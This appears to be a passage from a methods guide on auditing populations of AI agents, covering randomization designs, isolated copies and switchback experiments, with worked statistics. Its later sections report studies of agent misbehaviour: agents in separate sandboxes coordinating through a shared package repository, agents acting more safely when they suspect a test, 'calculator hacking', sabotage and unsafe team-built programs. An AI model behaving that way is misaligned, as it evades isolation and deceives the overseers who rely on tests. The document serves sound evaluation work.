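In the earlier example, 256 agents sit on a ring and each is influenced by the three on either side. If the auditor flips a fair coin for each agent, a run has two fully treated agents on average, each with a weight of 128. Suppose the auditor instead flips a coin for each of 32 groups of eight consecutive agents. The two agents in the middle of a group have all their neighbours inside it, so they are fully treated half the time. The other six also have neighbours in one adjacent group, so they are fully treated a quarter of the time. An average run then has 80 fully treated agents and 80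 fully untreated ones, and no weight is above 4.

Ugander and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimator grows exponentially with the number of neighbours under individual coin flips, but only linearly under 3-net clustering. The linear result requires a network in which the number of agents within $r+1$ hops is at most a constant multiple of the number within $r$ hops, for $r \geq 1$. Making the groups larger than necessary doesn't reduce the variance further. On a ring where each agent has one neighbour on either side and all agents respond equally, the variance is lowest with groups of three, the size of a neighbourhood.

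The algorithm fails when an orchestrator is linked to every worker. All agents are then within two hops of one another, so the first step marks the whole population and produces a single group.

Even in a suitable network, some agents will border many groups and rarely be fully treated. Ugander and Yin (2020) address this in *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* by drawing the grouping at random. In their illustration, one grouping gives two units chances of 1/2 and 1/32 of being fully treated, and another reverses them. The two units' contribution to the variance depends on the sum of the reciprocals of their chances, which is 34 under either grouping. If the experimenter picks one of the groupings by coin flip, each unit's overall chance is 17/64 and the sum falls to about 7.5. The weights must use these overall chances, not the chances under the grouping that was drawn.

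In some of Ugander and Yin's simulations, the variance fell from about $10^{50}$ to about 1. An auditor who runs the same population many times could draw a new grouping for each run.

Random groupings also make it easier to treat equal numbers of agents. Ugander and Yin pair groups of similar size and treat one group from each pair. If the grouping were fixed, an agent with neighbors in both groups of a pair could never be fully treated. Randomizing the grouping changes the pairs, so every agent has some chance of being fully treated.

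### The bias from links between groups

The weighted estimator leaves out agents with mixed neighbours, and it needs a correct list of who influences whom. A simple comparison of all treated agents with all untreated agents needs neither, but influence between groups biases it. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, calculate this bias for outcomes that are linear in the assignment:

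$$y_i = a_i + \sum_{j} b_{ij}\, z_j$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the effect on agent $i$ of treating agent $j$, so $b_{ii}$ is the effect of treating agent $i$ itself. The whole-population effect is the sum of $b_{ij}$ over all $j$, averaged over agents $i$. The simple comparison includes only the $b_{ij}$ from agent $i$'s own group when independent coin flips assign treatment to groups, and only $b_{ii}$ when they assign it to individual agents.

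In the invented population of 100 agents, the own effect is 0.10 and the full spillover is 0.30, so the whole-population effect is 0.40. Divide the agents into ten groups of ten and flip a fair coin for each group. Suppose that 80% of the influence an agent receives comes from its own group. The spillover is then 0.24 from inside the group and 0.06 from outside. On average, half of the outside agents are treated, whichever group the agent is in, so they add 0.03 to every agent's probability of breaking the rule:

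- A treated agent breaks the rule with probability 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.42.
- An untreated agent breaks it with probability 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

The difference is 0.34. It falls short of 0.40 by the 0.06 that comes from outside the group.

If all agents influence each other equally, an agent's nine groupmates account for only 9/99 of the influence on it. The comparison then gives 0.10 + 0.30 × 9/99, or about 0.127. Randomizing agents individually by coin flip would give 0.10, so grouping barely helps.

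Treating exactly five of the ten groups lowers both figures slightly, because a treated agent then has four other treated groups around it and an untreated agent has five. The comparison gives 0.333 when 80% of the influence is internal and 0.097 when influence is equal. Treating 50 agents chosen at random also gives 0.097, so grouping makes no difference in that case.

Eckles and colleagues prove that, in this linear model, assigning whole groups by independent coin flips never increases the bias if no agent's treatment lowers another's outcome. It can increase the bias if some agents' treatment does lower others' outcomes. Suppose a new prompt adds 0.10 to the probability that an agent receiving it breaks a rule. The prompt also spreads a bad habit within groups, which adds another 0.20 when all of an agent's groupmates have it, and puts the operators on alert, which subtracts 0.20 when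 all the other groups have it. The whole-population effect is therefore 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.10. Individual coin flips give this answer, while group coin flips give 0.30 because they miss the effect of alerting the operators.

Leakage also tends to grow during a run. Eckles and colleagues model units that respond to what their neighbours did in the previous step. By step $t$, a unit's behaviour can depend on treatments up to $t-1$ links away. Groups that keep most influence inside them in a short test may therefore leak badly in a long one.

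The method was tested in simulated networks of 1,000 units with a yes-or-no behaviour that could spread between neighbours. When neighbours were mostly linked to each other and peer influence was moderate, 3-net groups reduced the root mean squared error by about 40% compared with individual assignment. When influence was weak, grouping sometimes increased the error, because it added variance and there was little bias to remove. Using only units with at least three quarters of their neighbours in the same condition reduced the bias further, but often increased the total error.

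Auditors can also deal with leakage by estimating it. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) combines individual and group assignment in one experiment to remove the bias under a linear model. The 100-agent example shows why two kinds of assignment can be enough. Individual assignment gives 0.10 and group assignment gives 0.34, so influence within groups adds 0.24. If the auditor knows that this is 80% of all influence, the full spillover is 0.24/0.8 = 0.30 and the whole-population effect is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

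If all agents influence each other equally, the same calculation divides a difference of about 0.027 by 9/99, which also gives 0.30 but multiplies any random error in the difference by 11.

### The cost in precision

Agents in the same group share files, tasks and habits, so their outcomes tend to be similar. Ten similar agents provide less information than ten independent ones. Let $m$ be the number of agents in a group, $\sigma^2$ the variance of one agent's outcome and $\rho$ the correlation between two agents in the same group. The variance of the group's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the group's average:

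$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which is how much grouping multiplies the variance. For 1,000 agents in 20 groups of 50 with $\rho = 0.1$, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The experiment is therefore about as informative as one with 169 independent agents (1,000/5.9).

If about 10% of agents break a rule, the standard error of the difference between treated and untreated agents rises from 0.019 to 0.046. An auditor who ignores the grouping would report 0.019 and might mistake random variation between groups for an effect.

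Adding agents to the existing groups helps little. A group of any size is equivalent to at most $1/\rho = 10$ independent agents, so 20 groups are equivalent to at most 200. Dividing the same 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten would be equivalent to having 526 independent agents if $\rho$ stayed at 0.1, but more of the influence would then cross between groups.

The correlation $\rho$ measures how much more agents resemble their groupmates than they resemble agents in other groups. It rises when a shortcut spreads through some groups and never starts in others, but not when every agent in the population chooses the same name for a code branch because they all run on the same model. If copying is so strong that all or none of the agents in each group use the shortcut, $\rho$ is 1 and 20 groups provide only 20 observations.

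Auditors can estimate $\rho$ from earlier runs, but the estimate may be too low if the intervention itself starts the copying.

### Choosing the groups

Large groups leak less, and small groups allow more independent coin flips. Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Causal clustering*, turn this trade-off into a formula. For a simple comparison with fair coin flips, the worst-case mean squared error is approximately

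$$\psi \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{n_k}{n}\right)^2 + \phi^2 b^2$$

where $n_k$ is the size of group $k$, $b$ is the average share of an agent's neighbours that are outside its group, and $\phi$ is the largest possible spillover. The constant $\psi$ depends on the range of outcomes and is 4 when they are all 0 or 1. The first term is the variance, which equals $\psi/K$ for $K$ equal groups. The second is the squared bias.

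Unequal groups increase the variance because each group's contribution grows with the square of its size. A single group with half the agents contributes as much variance as the whole population would if it were split into four equal groups.

The formula also gives a rule for deciding whether to use groups at all. With equal groups, they are better than individual coin flips if

$$\phi \geq \sqrt{\frac{\psi}{K(1-b^2)}}$$

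With 100 groups, half of all links crossing between them and $\psi = 4$, this requires a spillover of at least 0.23.

In the example with ten groups of ten, $\phi = 0.30$ and $b = 0.2$, if the share of neighbours outside the group matches the share of influence from outside. For a single run, the worst-case error is 4/10 + 0.0036, or about 0.40, with group coin flips and 4/100 + 0.09 = 0.13 with individual coin flips, so individual flips are better. Repeating the run with fresh coin flips reduces the variance but not the bias, so group flips are better from five runs on. After 100 runs, the error is about 0.008 with group flips and 0.090 with individual flips. These figures are rough because the approximation assumes many groups and small spillovers. The variance term is also pessimistic, since it effectively counts each group as one observation.

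Viviano and colleagues use this formula to search for the best grouping. Checking every possible grouping would take too long, so they solve a simplified version of the problem, convert the solution into groups and compare the results for different numbers of groups. The algorithm also gives an upper limit on how far its choice is from the best one. An auditor who knows only a plausible range for the spillover can choose the grouping that comes closest to the best one across the range, and needs to check only the two ends of that range.

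Their case study shows why existing teams may be poor groups to randomize. In data from 185 villages in rural China, about half of each person's ties were with people in other villages, so if treatment were assigned by village, much of the influence between people would cross group boundaries. For a spillover of the size found in an earlier experiment there, the algorithm chose many more groups than there were villages. In simulations where people responded to their neighbours' treatments, its groups had the lowest weighted error in almost every case. When people responded to their neighbours' outcomes instead, another method did best.

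An organization chart for agents can be misleading in the same way if agents in different teams edit the same files more often than teammates do. In that case, the auditor should group agents by the files they edit instead.

### Two-stage saturation designs

If the auditor treats either all or none of the agents in each group, every agent gets the same treatment as its groupmates, so the auditor can't separate the effect of an agent's own treatment from the spillover. Eckles and colleagues suggest a small modification called hole punching, which reverses the assignment of a few randomly chosen agents in each group. Those agents then get a different treatment from most of their groupmates.

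A two-stage design does this more systematically. The auditor first randomly assigns each group a saturation, such as 20% or 80%, then randomly treats that share of its agents. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* summarizes the four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined for such trials in 2008.

Suppose agents work in sealed groups of 100 and break a rule with probability $0.05 + 0.10\,z_i + 0.30\,s_i$, where $s_i$ is the treated share of the agent's groupmates. The probabilities are about 0.11 for untreated agents and 0.21 for treated ones at 20% saturation, and about 0.29 and 0.39 at 80% saturation.

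| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (own) | Treated and untreated agents at the same saturation | 0.10 |
| Indirect (spillover) | Untreated agents at 80% and at 20% | 0.18 |
| Total | Treated agents at 80% and untreated agents at 20% | 0.28 |
| Overall | All agents at 80% and all agents at 20% | 0.24 |

The total effect in this table differs from the whole-population effect, which is 0.40. To measure the whole-population effect without extrapolating, the auditor would also need groups at 0% and 100%. Intermediate saturations show the shape of the response. If agents adopt a shortcut only after several others use it, groups at 2%, 5% and 10% could show roughly where copying begins, which a comparison of 0% with 100% could not.

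*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that used this design. The researchers randomized villages to different dosages and then chose households at random within them. This let them estimate both the effect on treated households and the spillover onto untreated ones.

Each extra saturation leaves fewer groups at each level, so standard large-sample formulas may be unreliable. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, give tests that remain valid with few groups. Their main test asks whether raising the saturation changes the outcomes of untreated units. They illustrate it with groups of five, two at 60% saturation and two at 20%:

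1. Before assigning the treatment, fix how many untreated units to use from each group. A group has two untreated units at 60% and four at 20%, so the number can't exceed two.
2. After the assignment, pick two untreated units at random from each group and average their outcomes.
3. Shuffle the labels "60%" and "20%" among the four groups. There are six possible arrangements.
4. Compute the difference between the 60% and 20% groups for every arrangement. The p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the real one.

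Suppose the averages are 5 and 4 broken rules in the 60% groups and 3 and 2 in the 20% groups. The real difference is 2, the largest from any of the six possible assignments, so the p-value is 1/6, the lowest that four groups can give. The minimum is 1/20 with three groups per level and 1/70 with four per level.

The number of units may differ between groups, but it must not depend on the group's saturation. Every pair of units in a group is then equally likely to be chosen at either saturation, so the choice doesn't favour any arrangement of the labels. The chosen units' own treatment stays fixed, as in the earlier tests with focal agents.

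Liu and colleagues extend the test to the hypothesis that higher saturation raises no untreated unit's outcome by more than a chosen limit. Rejecting this hypothesis means that at least one unit exceeded the limit, even if the average effect is small. The test therefore suits a safety requirement that applies to every agent. The outcome should be a count or severity score, because with a yes-or-no outcome a limit between 0 and 1 is equivalent to a limit of zero.

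Another test checks whether outcomes never fall as saturation rises. But Liu and colleagues rely on a large-sample approximation to test the weaker hypothesis that spillover is zero on average. All these tests also assume that groups don't influence one another and that only the number of treated groupmates matters, not which ones. If either assumption is wrong, a rejection may reflect that error rather than a false hypothesis.

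### Groups for AI agents and the links between them

For deployed agents, the obvious groups follow the resources that agents share:

| Group | Influence it should contain | Links that could cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer workspace | Shared files, messages between colleagues | A monitor for all customers, a common package repository |
| Task queue | Competition for jobs, waiting times | Agents that take jobs from two queues, code reused between jobs |
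| Shared memory | Copied notes and habits | Agents that write to several memories, periodic merging of notes |

The groupings may overlap. Suppose 1,000 agents work in 40 customer workspaces of 25, and every five workspaces share a task queue. To keep competition for jobs within groups, the auditor has to assign the prompt by queue, which gives eight groups instead of 40. If the within-group correlation is 0.1, this reduces the equivalent number of independent agents from about 294 to 75. The larger groups are worth this loss of precision only if competition in the queue substantially affects the outcome.

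Before assigning interventions, the auditor can use permissions and logs to estimate what share of each agent's links go outside its group. The estimate may be too low if agents are linked through unknown channels. For example, a grouping based on the intended design would have missed the package repository that linked the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

Links through a shared monitor or grader are harder to contain because they can connect all the groups. Suppose ten groups each raise five alerts a day, and human reviewers can check 50 a day in total. A new prompt doubles the alerts from any group that gets it. If no group has the prompt, the reviewers check every alert. If all ten groups have it, the reviewers check 50 of 100 alerts, which leaves an average of five unchecked per group.

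Now suppose the auditor gives the prompt to half the groups. There are 75 alerts, and a third go unchecked. Treated groups have about 3.3 unchecked alerts each and untreated groups have about 1.7. The difference of about 1.7 is a third of the true effect of five. Choosing different groups would not fix this, because every group depends on the same reviewers. If the auditor instead reserved five checks a day for each group, treated groups would have five unchecked alerts each and untreated groups none, which gives the correct answer.

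Using the same automated grader for every group causes no leakage if it scores each piece of work by fixed rules and agents in different groups don't share what they learn about it. If the grader instead ranks submissions against one another, better work from treated agents lowers the scores of untreated ones.

A model update during an audit affects every group, but it isn't necessarily interference. If the provider would have made the same update without the treatment, the update isn't interference, but the result describes a mixture of the old and new models. If the provider trained the update on work by treated agents, it carries the effects of the treatment into the untreated groups. Freezing the model version during the audit prevents both problems. When the auditor can't freeze or divide a shared resource, the remaining option is to use whole populations as the units.

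## Running separate copies of a whole population

If every agent can affect every other, influence will cross the boundaries between groups wherever the auditor draws them. The auditor can instead run the whole population many times, giving the intervention to all the agents in some runs and to none in the others. This is possible because software agents, unlike cities or markets, can be copied along with their files and messages.

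The average difference between treated and untreated copies estimates the whole-population effect. The auditor needs no exposure mapping, because agents influence only other agents in the same copy.

### From a saved state to a p-value

The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the starting state, including the agents' files, messages, memories, tools, permissions and model versions.
2. Start each copy from that state in its own environment, with no storage, queue or message channel in common with the others.
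3. Choose at random which copies get the intervention, and run treated and untreated copies at about the same time.
4. Reduce each run to one number chosen in advance, such as the share of agents that broke a rule.
5. Compare these numbers with an exact permutation test.

The saved state must include the memory of running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' working environments, treats these as two parts that must match. If the auditor restores only the files, the programs will still be in their later state. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes live forking, which clones a running session without relaunching its tools.

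A clone can also differ from the original by design. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a forked agent loses its pending model actions and any expired permissions, and the snapshot leaves out the state of outside providers. The auditor should therefore compare forks with other forks rather than with the original run.

Copies of one saved state also share its history. If the agents had already started imitating a forbidden shortcut when the auditor saved the state, the results apply to populations where imitation has begun. To cover more situations, the auditor can save several states and run treated and untreated copies of each.

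For the permutation test, suppose the auditor runs six copies and treats three. The treated copies have 41, 44 and 48 rule-breaking agents, and the untreated ones have 4, 5 and 7, so the means differ by 39. Of the 20 ways to choose three copies out of six, only the real assignment and its reverse give a difference that large. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

In a two-sided permutation test, comparing three runs with three others cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however large the difference. Comparing five with five can give one as low as 0.008. A t-test on six runs can give a p-value below 0.01, but it assumes that run results are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful if copying among agents either takes over a population or never starts.

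The summary metric for a run should measure what the whole group did, because an average over agents can hide the effect. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put a number in the prompt of each agent in groups of nine. In some groups all the agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Both conditions used the same 216 prompts. With the model Sol, agents requested option A 160 times in the same-number groups and 158 times in the different-number groups. But none of the 24 same-number groups completed all eight jobs, compared with nine of the 24 different-number groups.

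### Thirty rounds of conversation between identical agents

Zheng and colleagues used separate populations to test whether conversation changes agents in ways unrelated to what they discuss. Each run had eight agents with the same model (Qwen3-122B), system prompt and settings. The agents discussed how to divide either a $10 million community grant (the Greenfield scenario) or $5 million for introducing AI at a company (the Riverton scenario).

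In the main condition, half the agents received a private brief favouring one set of priorities, and the other half a different brief. Agents then talked in pairs within their own half for 30 rounds. Before and after, each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up each agent's absolute changes in five traits, then averaged these totals over the eight agents to get one drift score per run, from 0 to 20.

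| Condition | Runs per scenario | Average drift, Greenfield | Average drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different briefs, conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| No briefs, conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Different briefs, no conversation | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No briefs, no conversation | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| Different briefs, solo writing | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

A sixth condition, with seven runs per scenario, gave every agent the same brief and let all eight talk to one another. It differed from the main condition in both the briefs and the network, so the researchers used it only for description.

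With different briefs, conversation raised the drift by 0.92 in Greenfield and 0.91 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. In Greenfield, all eight runs with conversation had more drift than any of the five without it. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and no other division gives such a large difference, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. In Riverton, the p-value is 0.004.

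Agents drifted a little even without conversation, because the model's answers were partly random. When the researchers repeated the questionnaires with the temperature set to zero, agents that had not talked gave the same answers both times. At that setting, the effect of conversation was 1.23 in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton.

However, agents that talk for 30 rounds also write a lot of text and build up memories. The solo condition tested whether this was enough to cause the drift. Each agent made the same number of model calls as in the main condition, but used them to reason privately about the budget, with instructions not to address or imagine another person. Compared with a brief alone, solo writing raised the drift by 0.69 in Greenfield and 0.71 in Riverton, about three quarters of the effect of conversation.

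The remaining difference between conversation and solo writing was 0.23 in Greenfield (p = 0.14) and 0.20 in Riverton (p = 0.39). The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that 30 rounds of activity change the answers, but not that the other agents' influence does. If the true differences and the variation between runs were as observed, an 80% chance of detecting the differences would require about 18 runs per condition in Greenfield and 43 in Riverton. The solo runs also used a different server configuration, and the two conditions may have differed in length, because nobody recorded how much text the conversations used.

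When an auditor switches off a communication channel to test its effect, the agents may also do less work. A control in which agents do about as much work alone as they do with the channel on helps separate the effect of communication from the effect of doing more work.

Zheng and colleagues' data also show how much the choice of unit of analysis matters. In a smaller test without the usual memory system, they compared three runs with conversation to three without. The p-value for Greenfield is about 0.00000006 if the 24 agents in each condition are treated as independent, but 0.10 if the run is the unit.

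The paper's title states that social interaction breaks the independence of copies, but the direct evidence for this is weak. The estimated correlation between agents in the same run ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and the highest value came from a condition in which agents never talked. With so few runs, the estimates are also too rough to show that the agents were independent. The run is still the right unit because its agents could influence one another and the researchers assigned all eight to the same condition together.

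The effect also depended on the model. In tests comparing eight runs with five, conversation raised drift by 1.65 in Greenfield and 1.29 in Riverton for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by only 0.11 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1-mini. These tests had no solo condition.

### A team of coders compared with one

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran whole teams and single agents on the same tasks. This shows what would have happened if a single agent had done all the work, which removing one member of a team cannot show. Their standard team had a manager and eight coders, all on the same model. They repeated each combination of model and team design about 30 times, using five Anthropic models.

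In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the test data. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught among 100 test patients. Compared with a single agent, the team's score was lower by these amounts:

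| Model | Drop in safety score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |

In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other four models had drops of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on the other.

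The researchers then changed how the teams worked. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable change was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to edit any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single-agent range.

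To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that responsibility becomes diffuse in teams, so that each coder looks after its own module and nobody checks the whole program.

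This explanation is plausible but less certain than the gap. The researchers randomized neither testing nor fixing, so teams that tested their program may have differed in other ways, such as having clearer instructions from the manager. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. An auditor could check the explanation directly by forcing an agent to test the complete program in half the runs.

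The analysis also left out runs that timed out or failed. If teams fail more often than single agents, or fail on different kinds of runs, the remaining runs no longer give a fair comparison. An auditor should decide in advance how to score a failed run and include every run that was started.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The members of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different users but needed the same resource. It compared a coordinator, one agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in others. The study used 77 scenarios in four environments and, by default, ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement.

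The table compares the coordinator with teams that could exchange messages. For the token budget and the merge queue, the score is the value of the completed work as a share of the highest possible value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs.

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
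|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

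Removing the message channel had opposite effects in different environments. In the token budget environment, it lowered Opus 5's score from 30% to 7%. In the clinic, the team without the channel did better, scoring 81.0% against 69.5% in the runs the two teams had in common. Agents in the clinic could still share information by reading one another's patient notes.

Messages also failed to help when they arrived too late. In the personal-assistant environment, the agent that placed the order was sent the special request in at least 94% of the completed team runs, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues therefore tried blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages. They reran failed cases with this change and, as a control, without it.

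With Opus 5, the request was honoured in 73.1% of the reruns with the block, compared with 45.5% of the unchanged reruns. When only a designated leader could place the order, the rate was 47.4%, about the same as in the unchanged reruns.

Repeating a scenario 20 times makes the result for that scenario more precise, but does not show how much results would vary in new scenarios. The study's intervals apply only to the scenarios tested. An auditor who wants to generalize to other tasks usually gains more from adding scenarios than from repeating the same ones.

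Token use limits both. One run of an Opus 5 team on each of 74 scenarios used about 3.4 billion tokens, so 20 runs per scenario would use about 68 billion.

### Copies smaller than the deployed population

Auditors can save money by running smaller populations, but a small copy may behave differently from a large one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In each step, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words. Each gains 100 points if their choices match and loses 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last five interactions and do not know the population's size.

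An agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. The researchers measured each model's probability of choosing each of the two words in every state, then used these stored probabilities to simulate large populations without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched games with live models. The method would be hard to apply to agents with long memories and many tools, which have far too many possible states to measure.

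For GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African", the chance that the whole population settled on "African" rose with its size:

| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

An auditor who ran copies of a ten-agent population would see "White" win in 28% of runs, but with 1,000 agents it would practically never win. In another case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

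Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what agents choose alone and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values. Their populations used a single model and let any agent meet any other, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to deployed agents. The results are still a good reason to test more than one group size. In a statement by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, senior author Andrea Baronchelli advises testers to "sweep the range" of group sizes.

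Other evidence suggests that small groups can make a system look safer than it is. When De Marzo and colleagues varied group size from 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own preferences tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck in a position their members would not otherwise choose.

Keeping shared resources in proportion to the number of agents solves part of the problem. If 1,000 deployed agents share reviewers who can check 50 alerts a day, a copy with 100 agents should have reviewers who can check five. But this does not help with a message board that everyone reads. If 2% of readers copy a cheat they see there, one cheat leads to about 20 more in a population of 1,000, but only about 0.8 more in a copy with 40 agents, where it tends to die out.

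### Copies that find one another

Separate environments do not guarantee isolation. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident ran in separate sandboxes, but they shared a package repository that did not separate its users' activity, according to Wijk and colleagues. Some agents noticed files that others had fetched and began leaving messages in the repository. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

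Some agents formed teams with others that had been given the same task, and called these agents their "exact duplicates". An auditor would normally have counted those duplicates as independent repetitions.

If copies communicate, a treated copy can change what happens in an untreated one. The permutation test still limits false alarms about whether the intervention affects anything, because that guarantee comes from the random assignment. But the difference between treated and untreated copies no longer measures the whole-population effect. The difference will be too small if agents in untreated copies pick up habits from agents in treated ones.

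Copies can also interfere without exchanging information. If all copies use the same account and the treated agents make many more model calls, those calls can exhaust the account's rate limit and slow the untreated copies.

The auditor can look for leaks between copies by running some untreated copies alongside treated ones and others when no treated copy is running. If the sessions run in random order and the two sets of untreated copies behave differently, the treated copies are probably affecting the untreated ones that run alongside them. The auditor should clear caches and shared storage between sessions, since messages left there could reach copies that start later.

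### Sandboxed and deployed behaviour

Even perfectly isolated copies can behave differently from the deployed population, because agents may notice that they are in a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs were unsafe when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% when it did not. These suspicions were not randomly assigned, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of tasks that raised them.

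Artificial tests can also make models look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an audit of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost nothing. The auditor therefore cannot assume in advance whether a sandbox will overstate or understate misbehavior.

Agents that suspect a test can distort the comparison between treated and untreated copies, even if they suspect it equally often in both. Suppose an intervention raises the share of rule-breaking agents from 5% to 45% in deployment. If agents recognize the test in 60% of sandbox runs and then follow every rule, the auditor will measure a rise from 2% to 18%, an effect of 16 points instead of 40. The comparison is even harder to interpret if the intervention, such as a prompt about safety, makes agents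 more likely to suspect a test.

Starting a test from a real situation can make agents less likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next response. How often the model seemed to think it was being tested was much closer to the rate in real use than the rate in traditional evaluations was. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release.

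The researchers' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in tools that depend on outside state. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

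These predictions covered single responses to human users. A copy of an agent population also has to reproduce what happens after each response, including how customers reply and how other companies' agents react. When those reactions matter and the auditor cannot simulate them well, the auditor has to run the experiment in the live population.

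## Experiments over time on one live population

A live population usually exists only once, and sometimes every agent in it can influence every other. The auditor then has no separate copies or groups to compare, but can still compare the population with itself at different times.

### Switchback experiments

In a switchback experiment, the experimenter repeatedly turns an intervention on and off for a whole system. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to early studies in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk. Online marketplaces now use it to deal with interference. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company with a new pricing algorithm. Giving the new prices to only some drivers would affect the business of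 the others, so the company treats the whole city as one unit and switches all its drivers together.

An auditor could flip a coin each morning to decide whether all agents get the old prompt or a new one that day. Because every agent gets the same prompt, treated and untreated agents never mix. However, what the agents did under yesterday's prompt may affect today's results, which is known as carryover.

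Bojinov and colleagues assume that carryover ends after $m$ periods. They use the outcome of period $t$ only if the treatment was the same in that period and the $m$ periods before it, and they divide it by the probability of this happening:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} Y_t\left[\frac{A_t}{\Pr(A_t=1)} - \frac{B_t}{\Pr(B_t=1)}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of periods, $A_t$ is 1 if the treatment was on throughout those $m+1$ periods, and $B_t$ is 1 if it was off throughout.

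Suppose an experiment lasts four hours, carryover lasts one hour, and the treatment is on for the first two hours and off for the last two. Only hours 2 and 4 are usable, because the conditions before hour 1 are unknown and hour 3 follows a switch. If the auditor flipped a coin every hour, each usable pattern had a probability of 1/4, so the estimate is $(4Y_2 - 4Y_4)/3$. If the auditor flipped only at hours 1 and 3, each had a probability of 1/2, so the estimate is $(2Y_2 - 2Y_4)/3$. Flipping less often makes the weights smaller but gives fewer independent comparisons.

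Bojinov and colleagues find the schedule with the lowest worst-case variance. It flips a fair coin at the start of each block. Each block lasts one carryover length, except the first and last, which are twice as long. With 12 periods and a carryover length of $m = 2$, the flips come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

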